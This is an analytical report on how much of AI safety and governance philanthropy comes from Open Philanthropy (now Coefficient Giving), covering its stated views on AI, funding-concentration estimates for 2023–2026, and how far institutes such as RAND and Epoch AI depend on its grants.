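# Open Philanthropy's Share of AI Governance Funding and Its Influence on Research Priorities

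## Who are Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and what do they say about AI?

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is an American organisation that researches charitable causes and recommends grants for donors to make. Most of the money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. The grants fund global health, farm animal welfare, housing policy, scientific research and, since 2015, AI safety, which is research and policy work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that the organisation and Good Ventures account for "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding". When one funder pays for much of a field, researchers who need the money may come to study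 what that funder thinks is important.

AI governance overlaps with AI safety. Luke Muehlhauser, who directs Open Philanthropy's grants in this area, defined it in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) as the norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions that affect how AI turns out for society. He counted companies' institutions as well as governments'. Many of these grants go to think tanks, which study policy and try to bring their findings to officials and lawmakers. One is Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened in 2019 with Open Philanthropy's money. Some grantees receive general support, which they may spend as they see fit, while others receive restricted grants for a particular project.

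### From GiveWell to Coefficient Giving

Tuna left a reporting job at the Wall Street Journal to work on philanthropy, and the couple started Good Ventures in 2011, according to the *Coefficient Giving* entry in Kris Yotam's wiki. In an interview for Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* (2026), she recalled that they had a lot of money and no fixed idea of where to give it. Most people told them to follow their passions, which she said "didn't get us very far". They partnered with GiveWell, a charity evaluator founded by Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, instead of hiring foundation staff, and Good Ventures still has no staff of its own.

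The joint project took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). The two still share leaders, with Tuna on GiveWell's board and Hassenfeld, GiveWell's chief executive, on one of Coefficient Giving's boards.

Open Philanthropy's AI work dates from its years at GiveWell. GiveWell's August 2015 overview, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, described a very small field. Its two established institutes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, each had a budget of about $1 million a year. In May 2016, Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI would be a major priority for that year. He saw few organisations ready to take large grants, so the commitment was mainly of senior staff time.

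For most of the next decade the staff worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). The new name was meant to mark the end of that arrangement. Former programmes became funds that any large donor can join, and Coefficient Giving (2025) reported directing over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024 and more than twice that in the first ten months or so of 2025. It put its total for 2025, across all causes, at over $1 billion, which suggests that about four-fifths still came from the founding couple. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the outside money had gone mostly to global health. On November 30, 2026, Reid (2026) wrote in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* that the organisation and Good Ventures were still working together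 and speeding up their giving.

When it changed its name, Open Philanthropy was also more direct about the limits of its openness. In 2014 its staff published notes from nearly every conversation they had with experts, a practice that Coefficient Giving says "didn't scale well". Each fund now shows its own featured grants in place of one central database, and outsiders have more difficulty tracing the money than they once did.

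### How a recommendation becomes a payment

Coefficient Giving's staff investigate a possible grant and then recommend it to a legal entity that can pay. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* lists the usual entities: the Good Ventures Foundation, the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, and donor-advised funds at two outside charities, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and National Philanthropic Trust. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity, which makes grants on the donor's advice. The paying entity carries out legal checks before it pays. For an American charity, this usually means confirming its tax status, while a foreign charity may have to wait 45 to 90 days. A grantee with a restricted grant must return any money it has not used by the end date or ask for more time.

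Over 99% of recommended grants are eventually approved, so the staff, rather than the paying entity, usually choose what to fund, within limits set by the donors. Good Ventures declines some kinds of work that the staff would like to fund, as Coefficient Giving acknowledged, and the 99% figure excludes grants that are never recommended. Grantees' formal reports matter little. The staff typically never see reports sent to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and programme officers mostly keep up with grantees by telephone. Grantees may leave the funder's name out of their published papers.

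Tuna chairs the two boards that govern the staff, and Moskovitz sits on both, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*. Before the renaming, Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page also said that they covered the organisation's running costs. Their day-to-day involvement has varied. In Open Philanthropy's 2024 progress report, chief executive Alexander Berger recalled that in the earliest days, getting approval meant emailing Tuna. Staff later decided much on their own, but by 2024 the couple had become more involved again. Berger wrote that some decisions staff would recently have made alone would now reflect the donors' input, adding that "we're not a foundation".

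### Five propositions about AI

The organisation's leaders have published their views on AI since 2016. Five propositions matter most for a comparison with what grantees study:

1. Transformative AI may come soon, with at least a 10% chance by 2036 (2016).
2. The worst-case risks matter most (2016, and again in 2025).
3. Regulation should be proportionate to the risks (2025). Earlier statements held that it would probably be unhelpful (2016) or could be premature (2019).
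4. AI safety should keep the support of both American parties (2025).
5. Democracies should keep their lead in AI over authoritarian states (2025).

The forecast uses a term that Open Philanthropy introduced, "transformative AI." Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A more detailed definition gave three ways to qualify. AI systems could do, unaided, all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition. They could do, at roughly human cost, the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment or wages in 2016. Or an AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could itself drive the transition. Karnofsky was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would find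 at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and highly confident that it would find at least a 1% chance.

Karnofsky reached this view by relying more on long discussions with three researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, than on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers he thought were off the cuff. The three were close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. He conceded that they were not a representative sample and listed the risk of an "echo chamber" among his reservations. He also noted that most of the few organisations then working on AI risk had ties to the same movement. The funder and its early grantees therefore already had much in common before it made any large grants.

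Berger and Emily Oehlsen wrote in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025) that some of the early views now seemed accurate or even conservative. The expectation of transformative AI has since spread beyond the AI programme. Arizona State University's notice *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* (June 2026) advertised $10–30 million from Coefficient Giving for work on how AI will affect people's health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving's call for founders of new AI safety projects, opens with "The world is not ready for transformative AI."

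Open Philanthropy's position on worst cases has hardly changed. In 2016 Karnofsky ranked misuse and accidents above job losses and inequality, because he expected the latter two to come gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more attention from others. The worst cases Berger and Oehlsen named in 2025 were extreme misuse (such as the design of bioweapons), loss of control over AI agents, and changes too fast for institutions to handle. They were typically sceptical of regulation that does not reduce these risks, and often thought rules against smaller harms were too restrictive.

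Views on regulation changed much more. In 2016, Karnofsky thought that government regulation of AI "would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive", since it might slow useful systems or drive research abroad. He also worried that people the organisation paid to think about misuse would have an incentive to attract attention, which could lead to bad laws. Open Philanthropy expressed the same fear when it explained its first CSET grant in 2019. It said the new think tank might draw "premature regulatory attention" to AI, though staff believed that CSET shared their caution.

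Muehlhauser's 2020 post was even less certain. He asked whether tighter regulation in America and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or raise it, for instance by favouring countries with lower safety standards. He called this "sign uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether reaching a goal would do good or harm, on top of doubt about whether anyone could reach it. He added in a footnote that the organisation had no concrete list of policy goals at the time. Five years later, Berger and Oehlsen wrote that governments had "a crucial role" and should already be using many of the tools available to them. The work they valued included proposals to make large AI developers adopt safety and security practices, such as California's SB 53 and a bipartisan bill in Congress, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act.

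The call for bipartisanship is partly tactical. Berger and Oehlsen argued that everyone gains from avoiding catastrophe, and that the structure of American government makes support from both parties crucial. The funding is less bipartisan than this argument, since by Coefficient Giving's own account some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy are a poor fit for Good Ventures.

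The fifth proposition is in some tension with what the organisation wrote when it launched CSET in 2019. Its staff agreed with *Technology Roulette*, a report by the former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, that national security circles cared too much about technological superiority. They wrote that superiority "is not synonymous with security", because it does nothing to prevent accidents, and that a single-minded pursuit of it could make arms races and other dangers much worse. In 2025 Berger and Oehlsen wrote that it was "very important for democracies to maintain their competitive advantage in AI over authoritarian countries". The two views are compatible, since a country may want to stay ahead and still fear what a reckless race would do, and Berger and Oehlsen did include accidental military escalation among their worries. But the emphasis is different. They pointed to the competition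 between governments, above all the United States and China, that followed the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

A comparison with grantees therefore has to use the funder's statements that were available when each grantee was writing. A 2020 paper on how America could keep its lead over China would fit the funder's 2025 statement better than the one available in 2020.

### From beliefs to grants

Berger and Oehlsen sorted the organisation's AI grantmaking under three aims, which Tuna repeated in her 2026 interview. The first is visibility, which means knowing what AI systems can do, through tests for dangerous capabilities, forecasting and journalism. The second is safeguards against the worst cases. These include technical work, such as methods for detecting bad behaviour in models or preventing their theft, and policy work, such as safety standards and research on international institutions.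 The third is capacity, which means people and organisations. Grants for this go to fellowships, courses and career advice.

None of this requires grantees to agree with the funder. Muehlhauser wrote that he would pay for work that seemed likely to help "regardless of whether a given grantee has any interest in transformative AI". Berger and Oehlsen listed as one of their principles supporting experts who disagree with them, and gave examples. One group they had funded found that language models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens. RAND, a large American think tank and another grantee, found that current models did not substantially raise the risk of a biological attack. Open Philanthropy also ran an essay contest on AI risk and gave the top prize to a paper that strongly challenged its thinking.

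These are real disagreements, but both biology papers are about AI and biological weapons, one of the funder's own worst cases. A funder can strongly influence which questions researchers ask while leaving them free to reach any answer. It can also learn from the people it pays, so agreement between them may have started with the grantee. The question is whether grantees' priorities match these five propositions more closely than one would expect of independent researchers and, if they do, whether the money changed what people worked on or went to people who already agreed.

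## How much of the money for AI safety and governance comes from them?

Coefficient Giving accounted for about 72% of what the main AI safety funders gave in 2025. Its share is expected to fall to about 54% in 2026 because the other funders plan to grow faster than it does. Both percentages come from adding up a table in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1, 2026, by Manifund, an online platform where donors fund projects in public. The table covers donors with AI safety programmes, but not AI companies' own safety researchers, government institutes, or general foundations such as Ford and MacArthur. Including these lowers Coefficient Giving's share to half or less.

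### From $9 million to $1 billion

Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023) collects estimates of spending on AI safety in the years after GiveWell's 2015 overview. The Centre for Effective Altruism put the total for 2017 at about $9 million. 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, used Open Philanthropy's grants database to estimate that effective altruists spent about $40 million in 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord gave a range of $10 million to $50 million for 2020. Some of the growth between 2017 and 2019 may come from the switch from counting spending to counting grants, since an organisation can take years to spend a grant.

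McAleese made his own count for 2023 from the funders' databases, including work on reducing risks from advanced AI but not subjects such as fairness, privacy and jobs. Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mostly distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $30 million. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants to individuals and new projects, gave about $4.3 million. Open Philanthropy's share of the three funders' total was 57%.

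Open Philanthropy briefly had a serious rival in the Future Fund, which was set up in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund gave about $32 million to AI safety by August of that year and closed in November when FTX went bankrupt. McAleese's chart also leaves out the cryptocurrency worth $665 million that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, received in 2021. That gift is larger than the 2025 giving of all the funders in Manifund's table combined. The institute's published grants for 2025 came to only $7.08 million, so counting money received would give a very different result from counting money given out.

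| Year | Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | Field |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | — | about $9 million |
| 2019 | — | about $40 million (effective altruists only) |
| 2020 | — | $10–50 million |
| 2023 | about $46 million | about $80 million (three funds) |
| 2024 | $168 million | — |
| 2025 | $351 million, or $409 million in public grants | about $566 million |
| 2026 (expected) | over $1 billion | about $1,850 million |

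The figures of $168 million and $351 million come from Coefficient Giving's own *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) and cover money it committed to "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding". They are not directly comparable with McAleese's $46 million, so giving may not have grown as sharply between 2023 and 2024 as the table suggests. Giving has clearly grown since then. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than the $336 million in AI safety grants that McAleese had counted since 2017.

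The organisation's leaders did not foresee this pace. In March 2026, Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not "increase dramatically in 2026", because some teams might spend their time helping to start organisations that could use more money in 2027 and 2028. By September, the organisation was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI in the year, about as much as it had given to all causes in 2025.

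### The share in 2025 and 2026

Manifund's table combines published grants, funders' targets and its own guesses. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| Funder | Main source of the money | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Moskovitz and Tuna | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises | 60 | 200 |
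| Macroscopic | Its own funds (Swiss nonprofit) | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Over a dozen donors | — | 100 |
| SFF | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Several donors | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient Giving and others | 0 | 11 |
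| GTR AI Safety Fund | Jan Beckers | — | 10 |
| Manifund | Donors on its platform | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly LTFF) | Various donors | 1.2 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **566** | **1,852** |

Coefficient Giving's share is 72% for 2025 ($409 million of $566 million) and 54% for 2026 ($1 billion of $1.852 billion). Its grants are also larger than most. The 232 public grants behind its 2025 figure averaged about $1.8 million, while SFF's 88 averaged about $390,000 and the projects on Manifund's platform about $41,000. One average Coefficient Giving grant could cover a dozen salaries at a new institute for some time, but an average grant from either of the other two could not.

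Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100 squared), and a market of ten equal firms scores 1,000. Squaring makes a large firm count for far more than several small ones with the same combined share.

The index calculated from Manifund's table is about 5,400 for 2025. Coefficient Giving's 72.2% share contributes 5,218 of that, and the seven other funders with a figure for the year contribute 190. For 2026 the index falls to about 3,300, of which Coefficient Giving contributes about 2,900. Funding in 2025 was therefore more concentrated than an even split between two funders, which would score 5,000. In 2026 it is about as concentrated as an even split among three, which would score 3,333.

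The index treats every row as an independent decision-maker, but Moskovitz's money appears in three of them, so the index slightly understates how concentrated the funding is. It also doesn't measure how easily a researcher turned down by one funder could find another. Most of the larger funders in the table don't take general applications and look for projects themselves.

Changing the figure in either of the smallest rows, AISTOF and the LTFF, by several million dollars would move Coefficient Giving's share by less than one percentage point. AISTOF publishes no annual totals, so the $15 million for 2025 is Manifund's estimate. Manifund's $40 million figure for 2026 comes from private communications, while its own grants database has $25 million for that year. The LTFF's $1.2 million for 2025 comes from the fund's database and is well below the $5–6 million a year it gave until 2024. The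 LTFF closed in August 2026, and the Transformative AI Fund replaced it.

The large rows for 2026 matter much more. Four funders make up $650 million of the $852 million that Manifund expects from everyone except Coefficient Giving, and all four figures are targets or estimates:

- The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience. By November it had not published a list of them. Manifund's $250 million is an estimate for the whole year.
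- Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down.
- Macroscopic plans to give "up to" $100 million, and its interests include animal welfare as well as AI.
- Astralis had raised $60 million of its planned $100 million by August.

If the OpenAI Foundation and Astralis gave only those smaller sums, and Longview and Macroscopic gave what they did in 2025, funders other than Coefficient Giving would provide $482 million instead of $852 million, and Coefficient Giving's share would be 67%. Most of the fall in concentration between 2025 and 2026 therefore depends on plans that these four funders may not carry out. Forecasts in this field can also be too low. SFF expected its main round in 2026 to distribute $14–28 million but recommended $63 million, largely because Moskovitz joined it.

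### Why the counts differ

The biggest uncertainty for 2025 is which of Coefficient Giving's grants to include. Manifund counted 189 publicly listed grants worth $324.3 million from Coefficient Giving's Navigating Transformative AI Fund and 43 worth $85.0 million from its Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund. Manifund included the second fund because Coefficient Giving had split an older training and recruitment programme between the two, as the forum post *Big news from Open Philanthropy Coefficient Giving today* (2025) explained. But the second fund also supports work on other catastrophic risks and effective altruist groups. Without that fund, the share for 2025 is 67%.

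The public lists are also incomplete. Berger's letter mentioned more than 200 grants from the technical AI safety team alone in 2025, more than the entire Navigating Transformative AI Fund lists for that year. The gap is much wider for 2026. By mid-October, the two funds listed $287 million in grants, less than the organisation had committed in August alone. Manifund found three announced grants, worth at least $240 million in total, missing from the database: $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, more than $70 million for the technical lab Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is founding. Grants can also leave the lists or change date. The 2025 total for the Opportunities Fund fell from $97 million to $85 million in the two weeks before October 1, 2026.

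Coefficient Giving's own total of $351 million for 2025 avoids these gaps, but it is unclear whether it includes governance grants. The announcement of the total mentions technical safety, security and field-building but not governance, and the governance team gave over $140 million that year. The total probably does include governance, because the announcement's examples of large AI grants include one that Muehlhauser, as head of the governance team, helped to recommend. In that case the organisation's share was 69%. If the governance money is separate, the organisation gave at least $491 million and its share was about 76%.

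The $1 billion figure for 2026 is also uncertain. Manifund took it from Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). In May he expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures, plus more from other donors his organisation advises. A job notice from the same year, Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, gave the same figure for AI and biosecurity combined. The September announcement listed them separately, with over $1 billion for AI by the end of the year and more than $150 million already committed to biosecurity. It is the best evidence because it is the latest of the three and the only one based on most of the year's grants. If the job notice was right, though, AI would receive about $850 million and the share would be 50%.

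| Year | Assumption | Coefficient Giving's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Only the Navigating Transformative AI Fund counts | 67% |
| 2025 | The organisation's own total, governance included | 69% |
| 2025 | Both public funds (Manifund's method) | 72% |
| 2025 | The organisation's own total, governance added on top | 76% |
| 2026 | The billion includes $150 million for biosecurity | 50% |
| 2026 | Manifund's table as it stands | 54% |
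| 2026 | Four other funders fall short of their targets | 67% |

Multi-year grants make single-year totals misleading. McAleese noted that Open Philanthropy's annual totals used to swing widely because it recorded the full value of long grants at once, such as $11 million over five years to a Berkeley research centre. Many of the newest grants also cover several years. Redwood's $70 million is for two years, and Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is to receive $68 million over three. A list of commitments for 2026 includes all $138 million, although the two organisations will have about $58 million a year to spend. Kairos, which helps new people enter the field, has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. When a funder is growing quickly and making longer grants, its share of commitments exceeds its share of the salaries being paid that year. The difference could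 be large in 2026, but it is hard to estimate without knowing the length of every funder's grants.

Besides directing Good Ventures' money, Coefficient Giving's staff advise more than 20 individual donors on AI safety, so they probably have some say over a larger share of the funding than Good Ventures provides. These donors usually make their own grants instead of paying into a common fund, and a tally of funding could list such a grant under Coefficient Giving, under another funder or not at all.

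Moskovitz's money also reaches grantees through other people's decisions. He contributed $29.0 million of the $63.1 million in SFF's main round for 2026, and Tallinn paid the rest. He also offered about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new fund in which invited evaluators recommend grants. If these sums are additional to Good Ventures' billion, he and Tuna supplied about 56% of the money in the table for 2026, instead of 54%. The difference is small, but SFF is one of the places a researcher might apply after Coefficient Giving turns them down, and nearly half of its main round now comes from the same donor. SFF's evaluators do choose grants independently of Coefficient Giving's staff.

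Money is counted twice when one funder regrants what it received from another. Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. AISTOF gives some of its money through Manifund. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists both Coefficient Giving and CSET, a long-standing grantee of Open Philanthropy, among the research nonprofit's main supporters for 2025. To correct for double counting, McAleese subtracted Open Philanthropy's gifts to the LTFF, which made up about 40% of that fund's income in 2022. The overlap in Manifund's table is small. Removing all of BlueDot's grants, AISTOF's gifts on Manifund and the LTFF's contribution to Lightcone Commons would cut the $1,852 million expected in 2026 by about $16 million.

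Other funders' figures also include some work outside AI. About 86% of SFF's money in 2025 went to AI, according to the forum post *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, so its row is perhaps $5 million too high. The table has no 2025 figure for Astralis, so it may also be missing some of Astralis's early grants. Neither problem would change the 72% by more than a few percentage points.

### A wider definition of the field

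Philanthropy pays for only part of AI safety research. McAleese's overview has enough information to compare Open Philanthropy's share in 2023 under narrow and wide definitions.

To estimate what companies spend, he multiplied the likely number of safety researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, by each company's typical salary. He then roughly doubled the total to cover taxes, offices and computing, based on tax returns from two nonprofits whose total costs were 1.6 and 3.3 times wages. This gave about $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million. He thought the estimate was probably too low, since companies are likely to spend more on computing than nonprofits do.

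He put university research at about $11 million for 2023, nearly all of it from a new programme at the US government's National Science Foundation. Open Philanthropy was paying $5 million of that programme's $20 million over two years. Two grant schemes from AI companies added $10 million each, and smaller donors added about $2 million. The British government also announced £100 million (about $127 million) for a taskforce that later became the UK AI Security Institute.

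| What counts as the field in 2023 | Total | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, SFF and the LTFF | $80 million | 57% |
| Plus company teams, company grants, universities and small donors | $145 million | 32% |
| Plus the British taskforce | $272 million | 17% |

The last two rows count all the money announced in 2023 as spent that year. One company scheme paid out most of its money in 2024 and 2025, and a government can take years to spend £100 million. Open Philanthropy's true shares were therefore somewhat higher.

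Counting general foundations would lower Open Philanthropy's share further. MacArthur, Omidyar, Ford and Hewlett support work on AI policy partly because of AI's effects on jobs, rights and democracy, and Manifund's table includes none of them. The motives of general foundations and AI safety funders can overlap. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists $450,000 in grants from 2025 and 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where scientists from different countries discuss AI risks. The 2026 grant came from Packard's programme on democracy and rights, but its stated purpose was to reduce risks from AI.

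No equally complete figures exist for 2025, but a rough estimate is possible with a few assumptions. Adding McAleese's $32 million for company teams, $127 million for a government institute and an assumed $100 million from general foundations raises the 2025 total from $566 million to about $825 million and lowers Coefficient Giving's share to 50%. The company figure is certainly too low now, because it dates from when Anthropic had about 160 employees. If it were ten times as large, the share would be 37%. For 2026, the same additions with the higher company figure bring the share to 42%. About $150 million from outside Manifund's table would be enough to push the 2026 share below half, and a single large government programme could supply that.

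The total should include company and government researchers if the question is who pays for the world's research on making AI safe. But the narrow total is a better guide to where independent researchers who work on catastrophic risks can get money, because a think tank cannot apply to Anthropic's safety team for its running costs, and a government institute mostly pays its own staff. Scholars of AI policy have more choices if they are willing to write about subjects that interest other foundations. A foundation interested in democracy, for example, may well pay for work on AI regulation.

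Public research money is growing too. In November 2026, AI Forge, a joint programme of the National Science Foundation and the American defence research agency DARPA, was inviting proposals for awards of about $1.5 million each. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing time worth $250 million over five years. But both are mainly for technical work and would do little for a policy institute.

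### A check against climate philanthropy

In October 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) estimated that philanthropists gave $9–15 billion to climate mitigation in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies about $450–750 million for AI safety and security.

Manifund's total of $566 million doesn't confirm this, because it is for 2025, when Coefficient Giving gave more than twice as much to AI as the year before. The funders with known figures for 2024 gave far less than $450 million. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million, SFF gave $41 million, Longview less than $30 million and the LTFF up to $6 million. Adding the other funders on Manifund's list at their 2025 levels brings the total to around $300 million. On that estimate, climate philanthropy in 2024 was 30 to 50 times as large as AI safety philanthropy, and Coefficient Giving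 supplied a little over half of the AI money.

If the comparison with climate was right instead, Coefficient Giving's $168 million was only 22–37% of AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That is hard to reconcile with the "concentrated share" it admitted to in the same article. Perhaps its staff used a wider definition of AI safety for the comparison, or left governance grants out of the $168 million. Adding $100 million or so for governance would bring the 2024 total to about $400 million, much closer to the bottom of the range implied by the comparison. The comparison also used a round number in an appeal to new donors, so it probably supports only a rough total in the hundreds of millions.

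### How much of it goes to governance

Governance grants are hard to count from the public database because the Navigating Transformative AI Fund also covers technical research, training programmes and projects to prepare in case transformative AI comes very soon. Its grants would have to be sorted one by one. Trace, the grants database that Manifund introduced in *Announcing Trace* (2026), sorts grants by cause, but Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the labels and that they may be wrong.

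Subtracting technical grants from the total gives a rough upper limit on governance funding. The technical team gave $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024, according to Berger's letter. MATS's fellowship listing, *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, has a similar figure of over $150 million. Subtracting $157 million from the $409 million in public grants leaves $252 million for everything else, including training, career advice and community groups. Subtracting it from the AI fund's $324 million alone leaves $167 million. Either remainder could be a little too low because some technical grants were never in the public total.

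The governance team's own figure is lower and more useful. Coefficient Giving reported in its job notice that the team moved over $140 million in 2025. That is about 40% of the organisation's $351 million for AI, if the total includes governance, or 34% of the public grants. The figure also fits the team's goals, which rose from more than $100 million a year in an older Open Philanthropy hiring notice to more than $150 million in a later one, *Policy Advisor/Senior Policy Advisor*.

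Still, the $140 million is a team's budget, and some of it pays for work that most people would call technical. The team has supported Cybench, a test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and other security benchmarks. It also funds tests for dangerous capabilities and research on methods for checking whether countries are complying with an AI agreement. The line between governance and technical work was already unclear in 2020, when Muehlhauser listed every grant made "at least in part" for its hoped-for effect on AI governance. Grants for work on laws, institutions and company policy alone would probably total less than $140 million, though other teams' grants for training policy researchers would make up some of the difference.

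Governance also appears to have become a smaller share of a growing budget. Technical work rose from 27% of the organisation's AI commitments in 2024 to 45% in 2025, while all other AI commitments grew more slowly, from $122 million to $194 million. These figures again assume that the totals include governance.

Coefficient Giving probably provided between 47% and 72% of the whole field's governance funding in 2025. The other funders in Manifund's table gave $157 million that year (coincidentally the same amount as Coefficient Giving's technical team). If they had spent it all on governance, Coefficient Giving's $140 million would have been 47% of the total, but they also pay for a good deal of technical research. If they had spent about a third on governance, as Coefficient Giving did, its share would have been 72%, the same as its share of AI safety funding as a whole.

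General foundations affect Coefficient Giving's share of governance funding more than its share of AI safety funding as a whole, because most of their AI money probably goes to policy. If they spend $100 million a year on AI policy and the other safety funders put a third of their money into governance, Coefficient Giving's share of governance funding drops from 72% to 48%. Manifund calls Coefficient Giving "the biggest funder in the space by far", but Coefficient Giving more modestly describes its governance team as "one of the largest philanthropic funders of frontier AI policy".

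## Which policy institutes depend on this money?

Of seven institutes that work on AI policy, Epoch AI gets most of its income from Coefficient Giving, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) probably do too. RAND gets almost none of its income from Coefficient Giving. The share is less clear for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

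An institute's dependence on a funder is the share of its income that comes from that funder, and it can be very different from the funder's share of the field. For example, one funder might give half of the $100 million that a field of five institutes receives each year. It might pay the full $10 million budgets of four small institutes and give its last $10 million to a large institute with an income of $60 million. The funder's field share is 50%, but the small institutes' dependence is 100% and the large one's is 17%. The field share is the average of the five institutes' dependence, weighted by their incomes.

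Some institutes publish what they spent but not what they received, which makes their dependence on Open Philanthropy harder to calculate, because a year's grants can exceed a year's spending. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's grants to Epoch AI came to 83% of the money Epoch AI raised and 171% of the money it spent.

### A large institute with many clients

RAND's *How We're Funded* reports revenue of $469.7 million in the 2025 financial year, from more than 380 clients, grantmakers and donors. US federal agencies supplied $334 million (71%). Foundations gave $32 million, and contributions, listed separately, came to $59 million.

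Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*). It cited his earlier record at CSET as one reason for the gift. Good Ventures lists three more gifts over the next 16 months: $10.5 million in October 2023, $2.5 million in April 2024 and $6 million in August 2024. Matheny divided the October gift among a training programme in technology policy, RAND's graduate school, a new centre for research on China and a fund for research on emerging technology and security. The latest gift listed was $2.5 million in May 2025 (Good Ventures, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*).

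These five gifts total $27 million, excluding another from July 2024. The May 2025 gift was about 0.5% of RAND's revenue for the year. Even if all $27 million had arrived that year, it would have been less than 6% of revenue, so RAND could lose this funder and remain almost the same size.

RAND's AI researchers may be in a different position. Matheny put the $6 million from August 2024 into one unit, the Technology and Security Policy Center, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*. The unit is now called the Center on AI, Security, and Technology and works on frontier AI policy, AI governance, biosecurity and cybersecurity, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND Corporation AI Policy Research*. RAND reports its revenue by type of client, not by research centre, so the centre's dependence on this money is unknown. The gift would have covered 60%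 of a year's work if the centre spent $10 million a year, or 15% if it spent $40 million.

There is some reason to expect the higher end. RAND says it uses philanthropy for questions "too big, too complex, or too new for our clients to address," and catastrophic risk from AI fits that description. RAND's list of donors also includes two other familiar names, Longview and Jaan Tallinn, and Longterm Wiki lists a 2025 grant of about $1 million to the centre from SFF, funded by Tallinn. A group of researchers can therefore rely on three or four funders even if their institute has 380.

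### Institutes that grew on these grants

Epoch AI collects data on AI models, chips and data centres, and tests how capable models are. It opened in April 2022. In its first year, Epoch reported that it had 13 people and had received $1.96 million through one grant from Open Philanthropy.

Epoch AI has found other supporters since. In 2025 it raised $10.3 million from donors and paying clients and spent $5 million, according to its *2025 impact report* (2026). Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $8.57 million in grants from Open Philanthropy that year, or 83% of the money raised. The impact report also says that Epoch AI raised 40% more in 2025 than in 2024, which puts the 2024 total at about $7.4 million. Open Philanthropy gave $4.1 million of that, or 56%. Epoch AI lists no other donation above $80,000 for 2024, so much of the rest probably came from paid work, such as the mathematics benchmark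 it built for OpenAI. Over the two years, Open Philanthropy provided 72% of the money Epoch AI raised.

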